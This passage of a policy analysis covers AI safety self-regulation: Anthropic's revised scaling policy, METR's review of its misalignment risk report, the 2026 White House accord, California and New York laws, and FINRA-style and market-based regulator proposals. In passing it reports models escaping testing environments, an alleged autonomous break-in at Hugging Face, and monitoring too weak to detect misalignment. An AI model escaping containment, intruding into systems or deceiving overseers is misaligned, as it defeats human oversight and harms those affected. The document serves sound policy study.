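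Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests had proved too imprecise to show that a model was safe, or to convince anyone else that it was dangerous. The company had hoped in 2023 that governments would follow with rules of their own, but they had not. The highest levels required defenses against the best-funded state hackers, and no company could build those defenses without government help. Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer stopped while the rest went on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone.

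The argument about competitors is serious. OpenAI had already made a similar exception for itself in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. But it was already clear in 2023 that rivals might not stop. Promising to pause was easy then, because no model was close to the level at which Anthropic might have to do it.

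Money alone doesn't explain the change, because in the same week Anthropic refused to give up its clauses on surveillance and autonomous weapons, knowing it could lose the Pentagon's business. Most likely, Anthropic's leaders still believed in those clauses but no longer believed in a pause by one company. That should not reassure people who were relying on the pause, since it means a pledge lasts only as long as the company's leaders think it wise.

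### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The new policy did give outsiders a risk report to examine. In it, Anthropic concluded that misalignment, in which a model works toward aims its developer did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. METR published a review of that part of the report on October 20.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good aims. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

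The two organizations agreed in July 2026 that the risk was low, but they would probably disagree about how long it will stay low. If people are safe because the models have limited abilities, each stronger model removes some of that protection, and Anthropic builds stronger models. A company whose safeguards kept people safe could make its models more capable without the same worry.

The February policy replaced a promise to stop under certain conditions with a promise to explain, and METR's review shows the value and limits of the new promise. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing METR material that made the company look worse, but METR cannot make Anthropic improve its monitoring or delay its next model until the monitoring improves.

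### The accord of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, the White House came under pressure to act after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had got out of testing environments. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, a few weeks before the midterm elections, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

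Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the response. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson when they sat together at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg then spoke to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before President Trump's lunch with technology executives on September 29. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) broke the story, and Politico's sources added that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. The companies therefore largely wrote the pledge themselves, in about a week.

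Trump, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Both companies had signed White House pledges in 2023, and both run large cloud businesses that offer other developers' models as well as their own.

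The accord asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out one by one:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and the company should also make sure that its models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
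2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

A public company's accounts go through much the same layers of review. Managers keep the books, internal auditors and then outside accountants check them, and the board's audit committee hears from both. Unlike the accord, this system has published rules for the accountants to follow and possible prison time for executives who knowingly certify false accounts.

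Trump called the accord "morally binding," and nothing else bound the signers to it. He also praised the "tremendous self-policing" already under way, as Duball reported. The signers promised to meet regularly to work out standards, and they acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Those involved seem to have expected different things to follow. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done, according to Basu.

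On the same day as the pledge, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made reviews of AI models mandatory. Speaker Johnson, whose dinner conversation had started the process, told reporters that technological change had made the House's earlier proposals for AI legislation obsolete.

### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord had no dates. On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), which adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. One of his deputies is Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic.

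The task force and the six signers met on December 3 and agreed on a timetable. SpaceX attended as the owner of xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from the White House's statement.

| Layer of the accord | What the companies agreed to do | What nobody has defined |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 | How strict the minimum must be |
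| Internal team | Form it by December 31, 2026 | Whether it can overrule the people who want to release a model |
| External auditor | Hire one by December 31, 2026 | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, and when the work must finish |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by January 31, 2027 | What the committee must do if the review goes badly |

A company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards have to exist, so the auditor may sign on without knowing what it will be checking. The statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* calls those standards "internal," which suggests that each company will write its own. Cofone (2026) had warned in June, in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, that AI providers were increasingly setting the standards by which others judge their systems. Chemical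 companies also set their own goals under Responsible Care.

An auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly because those who work properly will otherwise lose business to those who don't. The accord gives developers no reason to pick the more demanding firm. It also doesn't require an auditor who finds a serious weakness to tell the government or the public, or require the company to hold back the model in the meantime.

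The timetable makes the accord easier to check than the promises of 2023. By New Year's Day, anyone can see whether six companies have announced a roadmap and named an auditor. A company that misses the date will have to explain why to a task force that includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against businesses that deceive consumers.

The Federal Trade Commission has turned promises into binding orders before. Facebook told its users that they could keep information private and then shared some of it. The commission charged it with deception in 2011, and Facebook settled by accepting an order about its conduct. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion after the commission decided that the company had broken the order. A developer that falsely announced it had an independent auditor could, in principle, face a similar charge and order. But the commission would have to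 show that the claim was false and mattered to consumers, which would be hard with a company that had only promised to "aim" for a board meeting. Duball noticed that Trump did not include the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors in AI.

### How state law turns a company's words into duties

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has made a large developer's own safety framework directly enforceable. The law also forbids the developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework or catastrophic risks from its models, unless it spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

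A developer can partly control which of its commitments the law covers. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53, and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. Two months later, it could therefore drop the promise to pause without changing the document that the law requires. Even if the promise had been in that document, SB 53 would have allowed Anthropic to remove it.

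Vague wording also helps a developer. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, which were missing. OpenAI answered that its framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. When one side drafts a contract, judges often interpret unclear clauses against that side. SB 53 contains no such rule, even though developers write their own frameworks.

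By early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 was publicly known, and California's own suit against OpenAI had barely begun. Plaintiffs in a class action over OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face also cite SB 53. According to Duball, they rely on a state computer-fraud law and use SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying its models acted autonomously.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will take effect on January 1, 2027, the day after the accord's first deadline. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They will have only 72 hours to report a serious incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish an annual report.

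| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much tougher. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. Basu reports that Anthropic's plans for a stock market listing pointed to a valuation above $2 trillion, which is more than 600,000 times the $3 million penalty. The amount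 therefore matters less than the embarrassment of a public finding and the chance that other plaintiffs will use that finding.

### Whether pledges lead to laws

People who defend pledges often concede most of this. They argue that pledges get companies to try practices that nobody yet knows how to regulate, and that legislators can later require whatever works. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* accepts voluntary commitments as a step toward binding law but warns against letting them replace it indefinitely.

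There is good evidence that the voluntary commitments shaped later rules. Three months after the July 2023 commitments, President Biden ordered developers to report the results of safety tests on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53. The safety framework began as one company's policy in 2023, then became an international promise in 2024 and a legal duty in California in 2025. Legislators would probably have taken longer and written a worse rule if they had needed to invent the idea themselves. SB 53 also addresses the weakest of the 2023 commitments by requiring a developer's framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights.

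The process can also go backwards. Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, which ended the duty to report test results. Companies that sign voluntary commitments do not always support binding rules, either. OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. That same year, all three opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made safety plans compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, and a milder bill, SB 53, followed.

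A pledge may delay a law by making it seem unnecessary. That is hard to prove, because nobody can tell what Congress would have done in September 2026 without the accord. The Senate bill might have failed anyway, since Trump opposed new AI legislation and Congress was already deadlocked. But the accord gave the bill's opponents an answer to a worried public that they had not had the week before. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded three days after the signing that the accord would need to be backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

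The states also wrote only some of the pledges into law. California and New York made it compulsory to write a framework, publish it and report incidents, all of which the leading developers had already said they would do in some form. The Seoul signers had also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control, and Anthropic had promised to pause. Neither state included these promises, which could have cost a developer a great deal. New York's legislature did pass a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but removed it before the act took effect.

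## An industry regulator under government supervision: FINRA and its proposed AI counterpart

Nobody could make every AI developer sign the pledges of 2023 to 2026, and companies that broke them lost little. American stockbrokers also write many of their own rules, but federal law requires almost all of them to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which enforces those rules under the supervision of a government agency. In the summer of 2026, both the chief executive of Google DeepMind and the US Treasury took FINRA as a model for regulating AI.

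### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private nonprofit corporation with more than 3,000 member firms. A brokerage generally cannot trade for the public without belonging to it, so a firm that FINRA expels usually has to close. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Thomas (2026) notes that this is almost as much as the budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees FINRA.

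FINRA's rules cover how brokers treat customers, supervise employees, keep records and watch for money laundering. A minor change to the rules takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A larger change needs public comment and then SEC approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026).

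FINRA's staff inspect the firms. If a firm or broker contests a charge, a panel hears the case, usually one FINRA official and two people from the industry. FINRA can fine a member, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The loser can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

### The SEC's growing power

Congress did not originally expect the SEC to be so involved. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hope never to use it. The Maloney Act of 1938 applied the same idea to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor.

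An August 2026 proposal from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls what happened next the "federalization" of self-regulation. The private bodies left gaps, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC authority over many more of their rules and punishments. The SEC can now "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any self-regulatory organization it supervises, and it also pressures these organizations informally.

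In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on Nasdaq, a market that the dealers' association owned, almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. Avoiding those prices kept the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at their customers' expense. In 1996 the SEC found that the association had failed to police its members and required it to put more people from outside the industry on its board. Dealers paid about $1 billion to settle customers' lawsuits.

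The courts have also limited what FINRA can do alone. It tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, through a fast procedure that would have put the firm out of business before the SEC had reviewed the case. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled that this was probably unconstitutional, because a firm that has already closed gains little from winning an appeal. The ruling was preliminary and did not affect FINRA's other powers, but FINRA now has to wait for SEC review before it can expel a firm.

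### FINRA's record on misconduct

FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, so outsiders can check how the industry deals with offenders. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used these records to follow all registered advisers in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, such as selling unsuitable investments or trading without permission. Roughly half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those found work at another firm within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

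Those figures include complaints that firms settled for money, so some of the advisers may have done nothing wrong. They also leave out undiscovered misconduct. The study is therefore better evidence about punishment than about detection. It reflects poorly on how FINRA punishes misconduct, since FINRA can bar people from the industry but many repeat offenders kept working in it.

Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, collects similar complaints. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it applied the label to none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, thought at least 13 firms deserved it. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply properly.

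The most famous fraud that FINRA failed to detect was Bernard Madoff's. His brokerage was a member for decades while he ran the enormous scheme from the same building. FINRA argued that it had no authority over the part of the business where the fraud took place. But the SEC also missed the fraud, despite detailed warnings, so the case is weak evidence for replacing a private regulator with a public one.

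### The proposals of July 2026

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 14, 2026), Hassabis called for an American standards body for AI, "much like" FINRA and under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would probably provide most of the funding, because the body would have to compete with AI companies for staff and pay for a lot of computing.

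The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. This avoids the main weakness of SB 53's computing threshold, since models would qualify based on their abilities rather than how developers trained them. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safety limits. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign and downloadable ones, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the United States.

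Hassabis also wants the body to update its tests often, perhaps every quarter. It would develop them with the companies at first and later write secret ones, so that developers could not train a model to pass them. If the danger grew, it could coordinate a slowdown. The plan does not settle who would appoint the board, which agency would supervise the body, or what would happen to a company that released a model that had not passed.

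The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI praised the plan. So did David Sacks, Trump's adviser, who preferred it to direct government regulation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for starting with volunteers, but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory.

Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, under which an AI regulator would report to the SEC (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, Claims Journal, 2026). AI companies wanted something more predictable than the government's improvised interventions that June, and Wall Street firms were worried about AI's ability to break into their systems. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal, but Trump had not seen it. Nobody had explained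 how the regulator would raise money, what it would test or what the SEC would do about AI companies. The SEC knows more than any other agency about supervising self-regulatory organizations, but as Thomas points out, it lacks the experts and secure facilities needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

### The companies' own standards authority

The federal plan stalled within weeks. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, 李 reported that the White House had drafted an executive order. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, however, objected to new AI regulation, according to the same account. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, adds that Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against such a body. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic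 to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already discussed forming a standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On September 24, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

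The working group wants the proposed authority to support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how companies should fulfill their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some people in the group doubt that CAISI has the resources to do all of it. People under discussion for the top jobs included former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was a possible scientific adviser. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

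Membership was also undecided, although the planners did not expect Meta or most open-source developers to join the first round of assessments. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the plan's enforcement powers remained unclear. As of early December, no launch, chief executive or list of members was publicly known. All three companies have agreed under the September accord to hire external auditors by December 31, so they will probably choose their auditors before the authority can certify any.

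| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | Treasury plan | The companies' authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal, agency not named | SEC | None |
| Who must take part | Almost every brokerage | Nobody at first, later every developer of a frontier model used in the US | Not public | Undecided |
| Source of money | Industry fees | Mostly industry | Not public | Not public |
| Strongest sanction | Expulsion, after SEC review | Keeping a model off the US market | Not public | None announced |

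### Why every company would have to join

Thomas, a Harvard law student when he proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026, starts from the competition between developers. If a developer spends more time testing a model, it releases the model later, loses customers, and may lose the investors it needs to fund the next one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two extra months of testing cost a company $2 billion in sales if its rivals release on time. If its rivals have to wait too, most customers have no better product to switch to, and the loss might be only $200 million. A company that would never accept the delay alone might therefore vote for a rule that imposed it on everyone.

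An AI counterpart to FINRA would need a statute, because only Congress can force a reluctant company to join and exempt the members' cooperation from antitrust law. The three companies' authority has no antitrust exemption and can't compel membership, so Meta can ignore its tests if it thinks they are too slow.

Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. Its developer would have to run more tests and, if the results were poor, fix the model or hold it back. If the developer released it anyway, the industry body could suspend the model and impose a fine. If the body did nothing, the supervising agency could sue.

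Compulsory membership stops companies from undercutting one another, but it gives them no new reason to protect people outside the industry. If the members would together bear a fifth of the cost of a disaster, they will tend to vote down any safeguard that costs them more than a fifth of the harm it prevents. So the supervisor has to push the standard up. In his July article, Thomas proposes letting the supervisor order the industry body to write a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and letting the supervisor write the rule if the body's response is inadequate. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, would limit developers to advising on safety standards, which government would set and make compulsory.

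### The charge of a cartel

According to The Straits Times, part of Aidan Gomez's "cartel" complaint was about "whose interests the rules are protecting." Hassabis's plan partly addresses this by exempting models below the frontier and giving open-source developers a voice on the board. Thomas adds that companies already spend billions on computing for a frontier model, so the cost of compliance would not keep a serious newcomer out.

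Those replies work better for a start-up worried about the cost of testing than for a company like Cohere, which sells to businesses. A bank choosing between a certified model and an exempt one may well prefer the certified one. Hassabis himself expects "significant prestige" to come with being a designated frontier lab. The case of the Nasdaq dealers also shows that a self-regulatory organization can shelter something close to a cartel for years, even under SEC oversight. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members. The public could watch such a small group more easily, but its members could also collude more easily.

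Thomas tries to address this through the makeup of the board. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Member companies would elect the industry governors together, so that no company had a guaranteed seat once the body had grown. A candidate for an independent seat would need a majority of each group, which Thomas thinks would produce governors whom the industry respects. This rule would also let the industry block anyone it feared. The supervisor could veto candidates as well, so the process might favor uncontroversial ones.

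### Money, access and secrets

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate the banks' products, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later collapsed. The three credit FINRA with giving public governors a majority on its board, but warn of "composition drift," in which those governors' outside interests gradually change the board's priorities.

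Their remedy is to separate three jobs from the start. One group, taking no money from AI companies, would define "safe" and "tested." The companies would instead pay for shared testing equipment through an engineering organization such as MLCommons. Evaluation would be the third job, separate from the other two. The division is sensible because writing definitions is cheap compared with running large tests, so a foundation or a modest public grant could fund the first group. Thomas prefers a levy on companies that sell computing power, which they would pass on to all their customers. That reduces any one developer's influence, though Google would pay the levy as a seller while also building models under review.

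The regulator would also need a right of access to the models. Companies currently choose when to give evaluators access, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements, and Hassabis's voluntary stage would leave much of that choice with them. A regulator with access to every lab's unreleased models would become one of the world's best targets for spies, and FINRA has never had to guard anything comparable. There is also no settled science of measuring these models. Benchmarks become too easy as models improve, testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate may mean little if the developer changes the model a month later.

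Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, also draws on financial history in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026). He accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organizations but thinks they cannot replace public oversight. In *Fear Itself*, also for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Wilkins (2026) wants workers and civil society to have a say too.

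The 2008 crisis offers some support for Steele's position. From 2004 the largest American investment banks could opt into an SEC supervision program. By the autumn of 2008 Lehman Brothers had failed, and Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had sold themselves to avoid failing. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the program and said that "voluntary regulation does not work." The SEC ran the program itself, so its failure is evidence more against voluntary participation than against private regulators. Participation in Hassabis's plan would also be voluntary at first.

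### What the Constitution allows

A voluntary standards body raises few constitutional questions because nobody has to obey it. More arise when Congress gives a private body the power to fine companies or keep their models off the market.

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let private organizations help run a regulatory program, but public officials must keep the final authority. The more power a private body has over a company that never agreed to its rules, the more supervision and fair procedure judges expect. A lab that could not release its main model might lose billions of dollars, so a private AI regulator would face the same objection that Alpine raised against FINRA.

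One such dispute concerns horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write and enforce safety rules for racetracks, subject to approval by the Federal Trade Commission. A federal appeals court in New Orleans rejected the arrangement in 2022 because the commission could refuse the authority's rules but not rewrite them. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. In 2024 the same court accepted the authority's rule-writing role but objected to its enforcement role. Other appeals courts upheld the law. In 2025 the Supreme Court sent the cases back to the appeals courts for reconsideration.

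A different objection is that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that it violates the Constitution's rules on who may hold executive power, because it enforces federal law through people the president did not appoint. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that has made this argument in court. The D.C. Circuit left the question open in Alpine's case.

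Morgan's objection concerns the central feature of Thomas's design, a private board that the president cannot dismiss. Thomas relies on this board to protect AI rules from politics because the president can now dismiss the heads of supposedly independent agencies at will. If Morgan is right, the board's protection from dismissal makes the body illegal. Congress could fix this by having the president appoint the governors, but the board would then be little more independent than an ordinary agency.

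Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarizes a paper by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas. Government has few AI experts, its procedures are slow, and it is badly placed to fund the research that better tests require. Frazier considers this a serious but incomplete argument for giving private experts substantial authority, because audited self-regulation has a history of recurring failures and constitutional trouble that its supporters may not fully admit. He also suggests that other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than one run by the US government. But the Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that allies would be wary of an American body that American companies fund.

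### Several regulators instead of one

The Cato proposal would split FINRA's functions among several private evaluation bodies, each chartered by Congress and overseen by an agency that already knows the subject. One for cybersecurity might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for all evaluators' tests. Evaluators within each field could compete to develop better methods, and audits of one another's work would show which were too lenient. The proposal partly resembles schemes for competing licensed verifiers, though it ties each body to an existing agency.

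In an arrangement that fits the Alpine ruling well, private bodies would write standards, run tests and perhaps issue provisional certificates. A federal agency would make any decision to fine a company, suspend a model or shut a lab out of the market, or would promptly review the decision before it took effect.

Dividing oversight by subject suits AI less well than it suits food or aircraft. A single frontier model can write malware, explain virology and run an office, so its developer would have to satisfy several bodies at once. Their conclusions could also conflict if a change that made the model safer for one purpose weakened it for another. No existing agency is obviously responsible for a model that escapes its developer's control. Cato acknowledges that companies may look for the most lenient reviewer and relies on CAISI's minimum standard to limit this. The plan would therefore depend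 heavily on whether CAISI, a small government office, could raise that standard over the industry's objections.

### How much speed supervision costs

The central difficulty, according to Cato, is that a private body with little supervision exercises public power without answering to the public, but every approval, hearing and appeal that Congress adds makes it more like the slow agency it was meant to replace. Thomas's two articles reflect both concerns. In April he proposed that minor changes to tests take effect at once, with the supervising agency free to suspend them later. In July he wrote that the supervising agency must approve all new rules before they take effect, because the Constitution requires it.

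For rules, the delay caused by that approval is probably tolerable. In the earlier example, a mandated safeguard gained society $0.5 billion a year until it stopped working after two years, then lost as much each year, for a net loss of $0.5 billion over five years. If an industry body replaced the rule six months after the safeguard failed, society would have a net gain of $0.75 billion. If government approval added a further year, the gain would fall to $0.25 billion, and it would disappear only if the whole delay reached two years. FINRA's larger revisions often take a few months, so a supervised body could lose some time and still do much better than a legislature.

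Stopping a dangerous model is harder because even a few days' delay could matter. But the constitutional objection is to a private body deciding alone, and a public official can decide quickly. Congress could let the industry body recommend a suspension and give an agency three days to accept or refuse it, with an appeal afterwards to a specified court. Cato suggests fixed deadlines of this kind, and proposes that Congress decide in advance whether a company may release its model under temporary safeguards while it appeals.

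A three-day deadline works only if the official can judge the evidence. An official without technical staff will have to accept the industry body's judgment, and the company will then be subject to a private decision that the government has merely signed. Real supervision therefore requires the government to hire many of the experts whose scarcity was the reason for using a private body. It would need fewer than the industry body does, because checking a test result takes less work than designing and running the test. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so fifty would cost about $50 million a year, or about 4 percent of FINRA's budget. Congress could easily afford that, but by Thomas's account it does not pass laws that let civil servants earn $1 million.

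## Private verifiers and insurers as regulators

The SEC can overrule FINRA but could not easily do without it, because no other body is ready to police the country's brokerages. To avoid depending on a single body, Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that the government license several private regulators, which would compete for AI companies' business and could lose their licenses for poor work. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has a stake in how governments regulate the industry. They first published the idea in 2019 and revised it in 2023.

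### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark want to fix two weaknesses in current AI rules. The first, which they call the "technical deficit", is that legislatures and agencies cannot turn a goal such as safety into precise requirements as fast as the technology changes. The second, the "democratic deficit", is that when governments leave the details to companies and standards bodies, those private groups also decide how much risk the public should accept.

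Despite their technical deficit, governments can write a precise test quickly. Under a 2024 Chinese standard, chatbot developers must prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. But as Hadfield and Clark point out, nobody knows how this test affects the quality and cost of the systems.

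They illustrate their own proposal with the danger that a model helps someone make a biological weapon:

1. The government states the outcome it wants. Here it might be high confidence that even the best known attacks on a model could not make it useful to a terrorist group seeking certain toxins.
2. Testing companies apply for licenses, and a government panel of experts judges whether their methods would achieve that outcome.
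3. Every frontier developer must sign a contract with a licensed company. It can choose on price and convenience, and switch later.
4. The private regulator designs the tests, sets technical requirements and checks the developer. It can also impose fines if the government has authorized it to.
5. The government keeps checking the private regulators and can suspend or revoke their licenses.

The developer's duties therefore come from a contract that the law requires it to sign. Private regulators could raise money from investors and pay engineers what AI companies pay, which few government agencies can do. They could also work in several countries. A developer might then satisfy many governments by dealing with one regulator, while each government would decide for itself whether to license that regulator.

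### Shopping for a lenient regulator

A developer that can choose its regulator may look for a lenient one. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) responds that a private regulator gains customers by being cheap and undemanding, but loses all of them if the government revokes its license. The threat of revocation is credible because other licensed regulators can take over. She thinks regulatory capture is probably no more likely than with a public agency, and perhaps less likely.

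The threat of losing its license deters a regulator more if it has many customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator earns $40 million a year from two developers, who pay $20 million each. If an honest report on one developer has a 50 percent chance of driving it to a rival regulator, honesty costs $10 million on average. A false report puts the whole $40 million at risk, so honesty is more profitable only if the government has more than a 25 percent chance of discovering the lie and revoking the license. With ten customers paying $4 million each, honesty costs $2 million on average, and the chance of discovery only has to exceed 5 percent.

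Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition among private regulators may fail where only two or three companies develop a type of AI, and frontier AI is close to that case. They also hope to make the government's job easier, since it could oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But there are so few frontier developers that the government might have to oversee as many regulators as there are developers.

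The government also needs results by which to judge the regulators. It can count self-driving car accidents and withdraw a license from a regulator whose customers' cars crash too often. But a good regulator and a bad one might both go ten years without a biological attack. The expert panel would have to judge their methods instead, which requires much of the knowledge the government was short of.

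Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would still need its own experts and enough money to supervise properly. As a warning, they cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two crashes that killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work and spent too little on overseeing them.

### State laws on verification

State legislators call these private regulators independent verification organizations. Their bills generally drop the most important part of Hadfield and Clark's plan, the requirement that companies hire one, and instead reward companies that do so voluntarily.

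California's SB 813 would have offered protection from some lawsuits, but it did not pass the legislature in 2025, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). In April 2026, Virginia enacted a law that only orders a study of the idea, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification.

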